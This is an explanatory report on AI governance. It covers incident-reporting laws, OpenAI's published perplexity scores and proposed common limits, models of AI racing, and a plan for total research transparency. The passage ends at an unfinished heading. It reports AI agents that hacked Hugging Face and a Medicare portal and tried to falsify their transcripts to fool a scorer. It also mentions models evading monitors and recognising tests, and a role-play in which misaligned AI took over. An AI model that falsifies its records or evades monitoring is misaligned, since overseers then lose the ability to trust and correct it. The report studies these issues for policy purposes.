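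A large developer also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but not while the model stays inside the company. Instead, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries that the public does not see. These cover any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, and they are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

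SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

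It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was probably large enough for the law to cover. Its agents tried to falsify their transcripts during a test meant to measure hacking rather than deception. But they were trying to fool a scorer, and a lawyer could argue that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach almost certainly doesn't qualify, since it injured nobody and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

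New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments in 2026 it follows California's law closely, but it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on training methods. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document how it trained the model, including its main design choices and the reasons for them, and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials have to protect any trade secrets it contains. The public receives only a summary of the content used for training. Companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice, as OpenAI has, also agree to send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time of release. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including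 five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The EU's rules are weaker on internal models. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. An explanatory passage adds that a model does not count as being on the market if its developer uses it purely for internal purposes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The research prototype that led the July attack would probably fall outside the Act. A company might argue that a model used only to help build its successors does too, although regulators could reply that such a model is essential to the products it helps to make.

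These gaps matter because developers may run internal models with fewer safeguards. After the attack, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

If the rules had applied, their deadlines would have made little difference to the first incident but a large difference to the second. The table's counts start on 20 July for the first, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, and on 12 August for the second, by which date it had documented the Medicare breach.

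| Rule | Time allowed | Hugging Face deadline | Medicare deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August | 27 August |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July | 17 August |
| What OpenAI did | | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September |

Even then, the reports would have gone to officials in California, New York or Brussels. None of the three rules requires a developer to tell the victim. Australia is considering its own reporting law, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

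### Confidential reports and public ones

The argument for telling officials first is strongest before a flaw is fixed. If OpenAI had announced the Medicare breach on 12 August, anyone could have gone looking for the flaw before Services Australia knew it existed. Publishing detailed logs is more dangerous, because they can contain working credentials and a record of how the attack succeeded.

But officials may not be able to judge the reports they receive. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and it would need specialists to tell whether a company's summary of its internal risks was sound. SB 53 exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests, so outside experts cannot point out what the office has missed. From 2027 the office will publish an annual account of incidents, but only with the information anonymized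 and aggregated.

Officials may also have reasons to keep a report quiet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* describes a government that wants American AI companies to invest in Australia. The breach also embarrassed the government because the portal was an outdated system. The documents that Information Age summarises show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Senior people in government had known for only a few days when Albanese spoke, so there is little sign of a cover-up. Still, without a legal deadline, the public depended on OpenAI and the government to disclose a breach that made them both look bad.

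Legislators, like the public, can have trouble getting information from developers. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI in August for the logs of its agents' activity. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the company's answer insufficient and complained that it had not released the logs. OpenAI had already shown more than a thousand transcripts to three outside investigators under a confidentiality agreement. It could have made a similar arrangement for members of Congress and their technical staff without publishing credentials or attack instructions.

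A sensible rule would separate news of an incident from its technical details. The developer would tell the victim and a competent government agency within a few days, even if it was still investigating. It would then publish a short notice by a fixed date, saying what happened, when, to whom, and whether the model was publicly available. Technical details could wait until the vulnerability was fixed. Hugging Face did something close to this in July, when it fixed the vulnerability and told the public within three days of the attack. Some old government systems would take longer to fix, so an independent body could extend the deadline for them. Neither the developer nor an embarrassed agency could extend it alone.

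Even a short notice shows criminals and rivals what AI agents can now do. This risk was low for the Hugging Face attack, since the victim had already announced that agents had broken in. The risk would be higher if an incident revealed a new kind of attack, and the notice might then have to be vaguer.

Companies may also stop looking for incidents if they expect punishment for what they find. Australia began considering whether OpenAI had broken the law after the company reported the breach. Making it an offence not to report incidents would counter the incentive to stop looking only if somebody could find out that a company had failed to report one. Outsiders found the wiki posts because the site kept a public edit history, but nobody outside OpenAI can search its transcripts.

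SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to a manager with authority over the matter, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It does not protect people who talk to journalists, as some OpenAI employees did about the wiki. It probably would not protect an engineer who disclosed a minor, unreported break-in at a foreign health agency either, because the danger would not be catastrophic.

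## OpenAI's publication of its pretraining results

Outsiders can learn from incident reports what AI agents have already done, but little about how fast the next models are improving. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki tracked that improvement by releasing scores for how well the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a body of computer code. Labs normally guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times. Pachocki admitted that the scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

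Sutskever, who was chief scientist before Pachocki, had expected OpenAI to share less as transformative AI came closer. Pachocki shared more for the same reason, but only results. Rivals can see how much OpenAI's pretraining has improved, but not which algorithms, data or architecture improved it.

### What log-perplexity measures

At each point in a text, a pretrained model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity measures how badly the model did, on average, at predicting the tokens that actually came:

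*L* = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p_N*)

*N* is the number of tokens, and *p_i* is the probability the model assigned to token *i* given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e^L*.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities average −1.15, so the log-perplexity is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the last token a probability of 0.4, and the others the same probabilities as before, would have a log-perplexity of 0.80. A log-perplexity of zero would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1.

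Pachocki treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining is designed to reduce. Researchers normally calculate this loss with natural logarithms, and the last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that OpenAI did too.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
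| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Productive use of a chain of thought | 2.48 | 40% |
| A later model | About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems | 2.14 | 47% |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown new capabilities | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small because the score is an average per token. Over 100 tokens, a model scoring 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 3.3 million (*e*^15) times as high as a model scoring 0.91 does.

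The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's internal code, which the company kept out of the training data. The scores therefore measure how well the models predict that code, and the same models would score differently on novels or medical records. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticised the common practice of reporting one perplexity figure for a mixture of texts, and built a benchmark that measures 546 domains separately. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies most on its code scores. He conceded that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

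### What the scores revealed

The scores have recently fallen much faster than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to the window where Pachocki expects new capabilities would take OpenAI five or six months at the newer rate, compared with about three years at the older one.

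OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. It says automation explains only part of it, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks AI could find many fundamental improvements to pretraining "as soon as 2027". He compares this with mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Once it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing questions came one after another.

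Outsiders had been unsure whether pretraining still had much to offer. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the scores as "great and rare transparency" from a closed lab and took them as evidence that it did. Competitors also learned from the scores, as they had from the charts for o1, that a line of research works, which could affect where they spend their money. OpenAI therefore gave up some competitive advantage even though it revealed no method. The loss was probably modest, because a large lab can measure the progress of its own pretraining and would have had some idea already.

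### Common limits

Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to continue. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of sufficient progress, which is developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. An industry standard would set the first limit and the conditions for passing it, and further limits would follow.

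His reason is that he expects current alignment checks to work less well as models improve and get better at noticing tests. AI will probably help with monitoring too, but he doubts that this will keep up with pretraining. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

Governments already use a different measure, the number of operations used in training, as in California's SB 53. But a developer that finds a better algorithm can build a stronger model with the same number of operations. For this reason, a METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone. His comments appear in Mowshowitz's review of the proposal.

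A limit of this kind can't work without disclosure. Suppose three developers agree to stop at 0.70. Each will hold back only if it believes the others are doing the same, and it can't work out their scores from their products. The test requires the base model, before further training, and a developer's strongest base model may be unreleased. OpenAI's graph does include an unreleased model. But no developer would have to explain how it reached its score, because a lab that gets to 0.72 with a new architecture reports the same number as one that gets there by buying more chips.

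Self-reported scores would be weak evidence once a limit existed, because a company can more easily make its model look worse to stay within a limit than make it look better to top a leaderboard. It could test an early version, or leave most of the code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage. Pachocki says that algorithmic progress can blur the line between the stages. Embedded assessors could check the scores by running the test on the actual base models, with text that no developer had seen. They would need to know something about the training to be sure they had the right model, but the company could tell them this in confidence.

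### Criticisms of the measure

Perplexity misses everything that developers do after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same score. In between, OpenAI introduced o1 and later reasoning models, so a limit based only on perplexity would not have covered the most important advance of those years. Pachocki acknowledges this in a list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. His proposal allows for "other measurements", and the limit would have to rely heavily on them.

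Comparing developers is also difficult, partly because they use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. In the example above, the model gave the four-token passage a probability of 0.01. If another tokenizer split the same passage into three tokens, an equally good model would have a log-perplexity of 1.54 instead of 1.15. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which divides by the length of the text rather than the number of tokens. If the passage is 16 bytes long, both models score 0.42. Differences in training data would still affect the comparison, since a lab that trains on more code will look better on a test made of code.

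OpenAI changed its tokenizer when it released GPT-4o, and critics worry that the graph does not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, later models would look worse than they were, which would account for some of the flat stretch between 2023 and 2025. But a change made in 2024 can't explain why scores began to fall so quickly in 2026.

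The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. It could happen, for example, if AI agents wrote some of the code in the snapshot. Newer models may have trained on similar code, and would then predict it better without being more capable in general. A second test on human-written text would help settle the question.

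Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows where that is either. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but about a quarter if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor even as each small improvement in the score brings a larger increase in intelligence, which would make it hard to decide where to set successive limits.

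The scores also don't predict which capabilities will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, observed that nobody had forecast which capabilities would arrive at which score. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear in advance, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for whatever comes next. Among publicly available models, benchmark scores rise almost linearly as text prediction improves. But Mowshowitz asks how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower perplexity, since many other things were also improving. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a reasonable point to pause and investigate, but it would not mark a known danger.

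### Have other developers followed?

Microsoft published its own result within days. Suleyman reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. At OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, that is about four and a half months behind the OpenAI model that scored 0.76. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use the data, so its score is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Suleyman called this a special case and promised to keep publishing Microsoft's progress on a common test. Microsoft's quick response is weak evidence of what a rival without these advantages would do.

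Anthropic had published nothing comparable by the end of November. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on research at Anthropic contains equivalent scores, though he has no inside information. He argues that OpenAI's decision shows the figures can't be very sensitive commercially, but that doesn't follow, because OpenAI said publishing had a downside it was willing to accept. Anthropic may also have a legal reason for not publishing. It had just sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz notes that restrictions on what it could say ran until 14 December. If it did publish the number, investors might also ask why it had not been in the prospectus.

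Cotra and Mowshowitz both want other companies to publish their scores. Mowshowitz doesn't mind if the scores aren't comparable at first, because changes within one company's series of models are informative on their own. Starting this way is sensible and would show whether the acceleration at OpenAI is happening elsewhere. But an agreed limit would need either comparable scores or a separate limit for each developer's test.

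### "Racing to the Precipice"

If every developer did publish comparable scores, each would know exactly how close its rivals were. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how this could make a disaster more likely. Their model has four main assumptions:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds AI first, so caution slows a team down.
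- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* stands for enmity. When it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A large *µ* means that skill mostly decides the race. When *µ* is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting safety.

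Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*) = 1, which means it takes no risk. A small cut in safety would improve a team's chance of winning, but the added risk of disaster would cancel the benefit.

If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is *c*/2. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.7, so the chance of disaster is 30%. A weaker team takes more risk because it would otherwise be less likely to win.

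If both teams know everything, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. The chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the leader chose 0.5, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would prefer that gamble because a rival's success is worth nothing to it. If enmity were only 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. The other team would get 0.3 on average from letting the leader win, and no more than that from overtaking.

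Public knowledge can also make a leader safer. If the second team's capability were 0.2 instead of 1.1, the leader would see that it was far ahead and take no risk at all. Knowing only its own capability, it would still have chosen 0.7. The average results, over all the capabilities that two teams might have, are therefore closer together than the ones in this example:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1 |
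|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but AI companies no longer have that option. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could say that teams were in effect ignorant of their own ability to build AI, because nobody knew how hard it was. A lab that tracks its models' perplexity knows a good deal more. The realistic choice is between the last two rows. Which is safer depends on how hostile the developers are to one another and how much they gain by cutting safety. Nobody has measured either for today's companies.

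The example describes a real danger in publishing scores. Several developers are only months apart, and a leader that sees how small its lead is may cut its safety work. But each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might do better by reaching an agreement, and noted that secrecy can hinder this by making trust harder to build. Common limits would be such an agreement.

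### When transparency helps companies slow down

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which studies when two rival firms would stop.

In their model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Every advance by the leading firm adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

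If the news travels slowly, a firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival responds. In that case, both may race until disaster strikes, which is certain to happen eventually. If the news travels fast enough, they always stop at some point, although each would rather stop second. How far they overshoot depends on the average delay. Cutting the delay from six months to one month cuts the upper limit on the expected overshoot to roughly a sixth of its previous value.

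Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, both firms race to disaster however quickly each can see what the other is doing. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, either outcome is possible, and learning about a rival's actions sooner can at first make things worse. Suppose a firm needs a year to find out whether its rival has stopped. Waiting to check adds a year of risk, so the firm may prefer to stop at once. If it needs only a month, waiting adds little risk, and both firms may keep going while each waits for the other to stop. If it needs only a day, a firm can safely stop first because its rival will follow almost immediately.

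Fudenberg and Koh therefore agree with Armstrong and colleagues that information can increase the danger, but for a different reason. In the 2013 model, a leader cuts safety when it sees a close rival, while in the 2026 model, a firm delays stopping because it can easily check on its rival first. Complete information can be the most dangerous condition in the 2013 model, but it puts a strict limit on the race in the 2026 model. The 2026 model seems closer to what Pachocki wants, since developers that publish scores regularly can react to one another.

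In issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the study that any slowdown would require companies to share information about their AI development and tools to verify it. He compares this to nuclear arms control. Anthropic has given rivals some reason to doubt that it would slow down itself. Amodei has called on the industry to do so, but Anthropic states in its prospectus that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

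A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), deals with the secrecy of internal models. It assumes that firms can slow down, pause and restart, that safety research advances at a steady rate, and that disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks an agreement can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

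Suppose safety advances half as fast as firms can develop AI at full speed, and two firms have both been limiting their development to the pace of safety. A firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development. If its rival finds out after one month, it gains only about two weeks. Firms would be less tempted to race secretly if scores for internal models, like the one in OpenAI's graph, were published promptly. Publishing scores only when a model is released would help much less.

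Even complete transparency would not slow the firms down if the risk of disaster were low relative to the profits from racing. Both papers assume that firms know how large the risk is, but real companies disagree about it. A developer that thinks the danger is small would use a rival's perplexity score only to judge how hard it had to race. It is more likely to accept a limit if it also sees evidence of danger, such as the transcripts from Hugging Face or test results showing that models can get around their monitors.

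## The proposal to make nearly all frontier AI research public

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues proposed "total research transparency", under which developers would immediately publish nearly all frontier AI research, including algorithms, code, experiments and training runs. They would keep model weights and a few other things secret. No frontier developer currently discloses close to this much. OpenAI's perplexity scores, for example, show rivals how good its base models are, but not how the company built them.

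The proposal is part of Plan A, the policy the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, its second long scenario. *AI 2040* describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

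### The agreement with China

Plan A assumes a deal between two governments that expect each other to cheat. Kokotajlo sets out its principles in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries would ban very rapid, automated AI research, make the remaining research public, and let other companies and countries catch up. They would also make sure they could undo the growth in computing power if the deal collapsed.

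Enforcement depends on controlling chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could decide where new chips go. They would trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centres the other side can inspect. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

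After several years of slowdown, the United States and China would each own many more chips than at the start, and could race much faster if the deal failed. Plan A therefore lets each country destroy the other's new data centres. One option is to use chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code. Another is for the United States to build its new centres in Mongolia and China to build in Canada, so that each country could seize the other's centres across its own border without bombing cities in either country.

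Each government would regulate its own companies, watch the other's research and object to anything that looked dangerous. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Researchers around the world notice, American regulators object, and the two countries' presidents bargain and shout until both agree to a ban.

A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the agreement has no procedure for settling such disputes. Governments would be unlikely to let a rival cripple their economies without first knowing how the two sides would resolve a disagreement. One of the scenario's writers replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than today's race. That may be true, but the reply doesn't explain why either government would sign.

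### Four ways to handle research secrets

The group compares four regimes, all of which protect the weights from foreign intelligence agencies, keep frontier models available to customers, and let each of the two governments check how the other uses its chips.

| Regime | What the public learns | Who can examine new safety cases | New methods that would leak (the group's guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
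| Total research transparency | Nearly all methods, code and results | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, with redactions | Researchers and auditors inside the site, and the public as far as redactions allow | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing about the research | Researchers and auditors who live on site | 14% |
| A halt | That large-scale research has stopped | Nobody, because there are no new models | No estimate |

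Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site but can leave it. The group expects most leaks to come from researchers who remember an algorithm and share it outside. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and stopping them from sending information out. Everyone else then has to trust the auditors' judgement. A halt bans AI research that needs a lot of computing power, so inspectors only have to check what the chips are doing. The scenario includes a halt of about six months in 2029, but a long halt is part of a different proposal, Plan S.

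The group recommends total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Someone who worries more about covert projects should prefer algorithmic security or a halt.

### How outsiders would see the research

Plan A would separate inference data centres, which run approved models for customers, from research data centres, which carry out training and experiments. People could send any request to an inference data centre, but only the model's answers could come out, and the public couldn't see customers' conversations. Companies would still own and run the research data centres, while American and Chinese monitors would make sure the companies logged their work.

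The logs would go into two internal databases. An opaque database would hold the weights, records of the models' internal activity, much of the training data and some training settings. No human, including the company's own researchers, could view it directly. A transparent database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the AI agents' chains of thought.

Outsiders could not browse the transparent database from home, but they could ask for a particular item or have an AI search it and write a report. Anything that left the site would also go into a public database. The group expects almost every algorithm to become public immediately.

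Under the proposal, anyone could also buy computing time in a research centre and get the same access as a frontier company's researchers. A university group could run experiments on a half-trained model or watch its training progress. It would be freer to choose its own questions than any of the embedded assessors were in 2026. In 2025 Kokotajlo had asked for at least ten thousand outside researchers to have access to internal models, but not to the training process.

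Everything sent from a research centre to the outside world would pass through a channel limited to about one megabyte per second. Users would bid for its bandwidth. Finished weights would travel to the inference centres by a separate, much faster route.

### What one megabyte a second protects

A one-terabyte file, which could hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to send out at one megabyte per second. Alexander writes that smuggling a model's weights out over the network would take "decades", but a file of this size would take that long only if the thief could use just a tiny share of the channel. The table assumes four bytes of text per token.

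| What leaves the site | Approximate size | Time using the whole channel | Time using a thousandth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pages on training methods | 1 megabyte | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| The 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small models | 17 gigabytes | 5 hours | 200 days |
| The weights of a model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 32 years |
| The text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 | 59 terabytes | 1.9 years | 1,900 years |

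The limit therefore works only together with the auction and the public record. A thief who took over the whole channel for 12 days would be easy to spot, so he would have to hide the weights in ordinary traffic. If he could use a tenth of the channel unnoticed, stealing them would take less than four months.

The limit slows the release of very large datasets, which is one reason the group expects a third of algorithmic progress not to leak. It doesn't protect training methods, and the group doesn't intend it to.

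Distillation is a more serious gap. Seventeen gigabytes of chains of thought are enough to train small imitations of a model, and someone could legally copy that much from the transparent database in an afternoon. Customers of the inference centres could also collect answers.

The channel would also let out about 86 gigabytes a day, or roughly 29 million pages of text. Nobody could read that much, so the public would depend on AI to find what mattered, as METR and Redwood did when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

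### What the group expects to gain

The group expects better regulation to be the main benefit. Under Plan A, officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which new designs to ban. If the evidence stays secret, the only experts with access to it will be employees of the companies those officials regulate. Rival companies could check one another and would have reason to expose a reckless competitor, but they would all benefit from lenient rules for the industry. Publication would let anyone challenge a safety case. It would also help courts and voters judge whether a regulator is biased or a company is complaining despite being treated fairly.

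Kokotajlo offers evidence from role-playing exercises in which people act as presidents, chief executives and AI systems. He recalls about two games in which the players restricted computing power but did not open up the research. Few people could work with the models, so safety research made little progress. A new administration later dropped the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. This is weak evidence, because people playing a game decided what happened, and the shortage of computing power also held back safety research.

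Transparency would also let many more people work on alignment, since most people with the right skills currently have no access to the latest models. Access to the models alone would provide much of this benefit, but researchers would also need to see the training to study how a particular kind of training produces a particular fault.

The group's best argument for publishing methods is that it would weaken the incentive to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text, but each company fears that a competitor will switch to neuralese and gain an advantage. If all research were public, every company would see such an attempt and could copy it at once, so nobody would gain much by going first. Confidential auditing can't do this, because a company that passes an audit still keeps its discoveries secret. But publication would also weaken the incentive to develop expensive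 safety techniques, because rivals would get them for free. Governments might have to fund that work or require it.

Openness would also make rules easier to enforce. A company planning a forbidden training run might work out what a few overworked auditors would check, but it could not predict every analysis that outsiders might run on its logs. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that regulators would not have to define every borderline case in advance, because rival researchers could see when a company was breaking the spirit of a rule and say so.

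Finally, total transparency is meant to spread power. Published algorithms would help companies in other countries catch up, and a public record of training would make secret loyalties much harder to plant. The record would be incomplete, though, because much of the training data would be in the opaque database.

### How much better would oversight have to be?

The group says that its leak estimates are very rough and that its members are not security experts. The estimates are still useful for working out how much total transparency would have to achieve.

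The risk figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose that if every new method leaked, covert projects and other misuse would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that this added risk is proportional to the share of methods that leak. Moving from filtered to total transparency raises that share from 47% to 67%, which would add 2 percentage points of risk (0.20 × 10).

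Total transparency is worthwhile only if better oversight removes more than 2 percentage points of risk. If the chance of a catastrophe caused by bad regulation were 15% under filtered transparency, total transparency would have to bring it below 13%. The public would have to prevent about one in eight of the fatal mistakes that officials and auditors would otherwise make.

The result changes a great deal with the first assumption, the harm that would follow if everything leaked:

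| Added risk if every method leaked | Added risk from the extra 20% | Share of regulatory catastrophes that total transparency must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 point | 7% |
| 10 points | 2 points | 13% |
| 40 points | 8 points | 53% |

Preventing one mistake in eight seems achievable if thousands of competent people can examine each safety case. Preventing more than half would be difficult, because filtered transparency already has auditors from two rival governments. The group's recommendation is therefore reasonable if leaked methods are a modest danger but hard to defend if they are a large one. Its plan to limit chips and slow research would keep the danger modest.

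The estimates also leave out timing. They count a method that would take a year to leak from a guarded site as leaked under both regimes, even though total transparency would give it to everyone a year earlier. They therefore understate the downside of publication.

On the other hand, filtered transparency is supposed to keep secrets but still leaks a lot. Moving from algorithmic security to filtered transparency leaks another 33% of methods, which is more than the further move to total transparency would leak. A government that has already decided to let researchers go home has accepted much of the downside of publishing.

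### Open-weight models and covert projects

The group argues that developers should publish code but not weights because a criminal would need little computing power to remove the safeguards from a finished model, but a great deal to train an equally capable model from published code.

This leaves out people who already have a good open-weight model and want to improve it. Plan A would ban new advanced open-weight models, but nobody can take back the ones already downloaded. As with R1, most of the computing power goes into pretraining, so a group that applied a newly published technique to an old base model could skip that step.

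Controls on chips would make this harder but might not stop it. If the world had 10 million suitable chips, the 1.5% that inspectors failed to trace would be 150,000, or almost 300 times as many as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Those chips would probably be scattered among many owners, but a small group would need only a few hundred.

Governments are a larger worry, because one of them could collect thousands of untraced chips in one place. RAND, an American research organisation, equates recent improvements in algorithms to roughly tripling computing power each year, and warns that leaks could save an adversary years of work. It acknowledges that these insights can escape through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, but thinks protecting them is "not intractable". Kokotajlo's group disagrees, and considers protection against the most capable states incredibly difficult. If RAND is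 right, total transparency gives up secrets that governments could have kept.

A covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips and all the published methods would have about a sixty-sixth of the public projects' computing power. At RAND's rate of a threefold gain each year, better algorithms would make up that difference in 3.8 years. Plan A expects to hold AI at about the level of the best human experts for several years in the late 2030s. If algorithms kept improving at RAND's rate during those years and everyone published them, a covert project could reach that level and pass it.

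The group's answer is to slow the discovery of new algorithms. Regulators would steer companies towards improving their models with more computing power, because inspectors can count chips but can't recall an algorithm once people know it. This would help, but it means that making research public is safest when companies have few new findings to share.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this was not enough, because somebody might publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on ordinary hardware. He wanted to make it a crime to share advanced AI research with people who lack a security clearance. Another commenter pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would both know such an algorithm under his system, and that either could use it in secret. Neither openness nor secrecy deals well with this possibility, but a long halt might, because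 it would give researchers less chance to find the algorithm.

### Research that embarrasses a company

The group admits that total transparency could discourage useful research. If a company has to publish every test, it may avoid testing whether its model lies or sabotages its work, and may prefer harmless studies that make it look responsible. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and other companies would see a bad result, so the company would have less reason to avoid the test.

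This worry is realistic, because AI companies already publicise their successes more readily than their bad test results. Plan A would partly address it, since outsiders could buy computing time and run the embarrassing tests themselves, but they might not know what to look for. The people who work with a model every day are often the first to notice something odd, and under total transparency they would have a reason not to write it down. A rule requiring certain tests would help only with known dangers.

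### Krier's criticism

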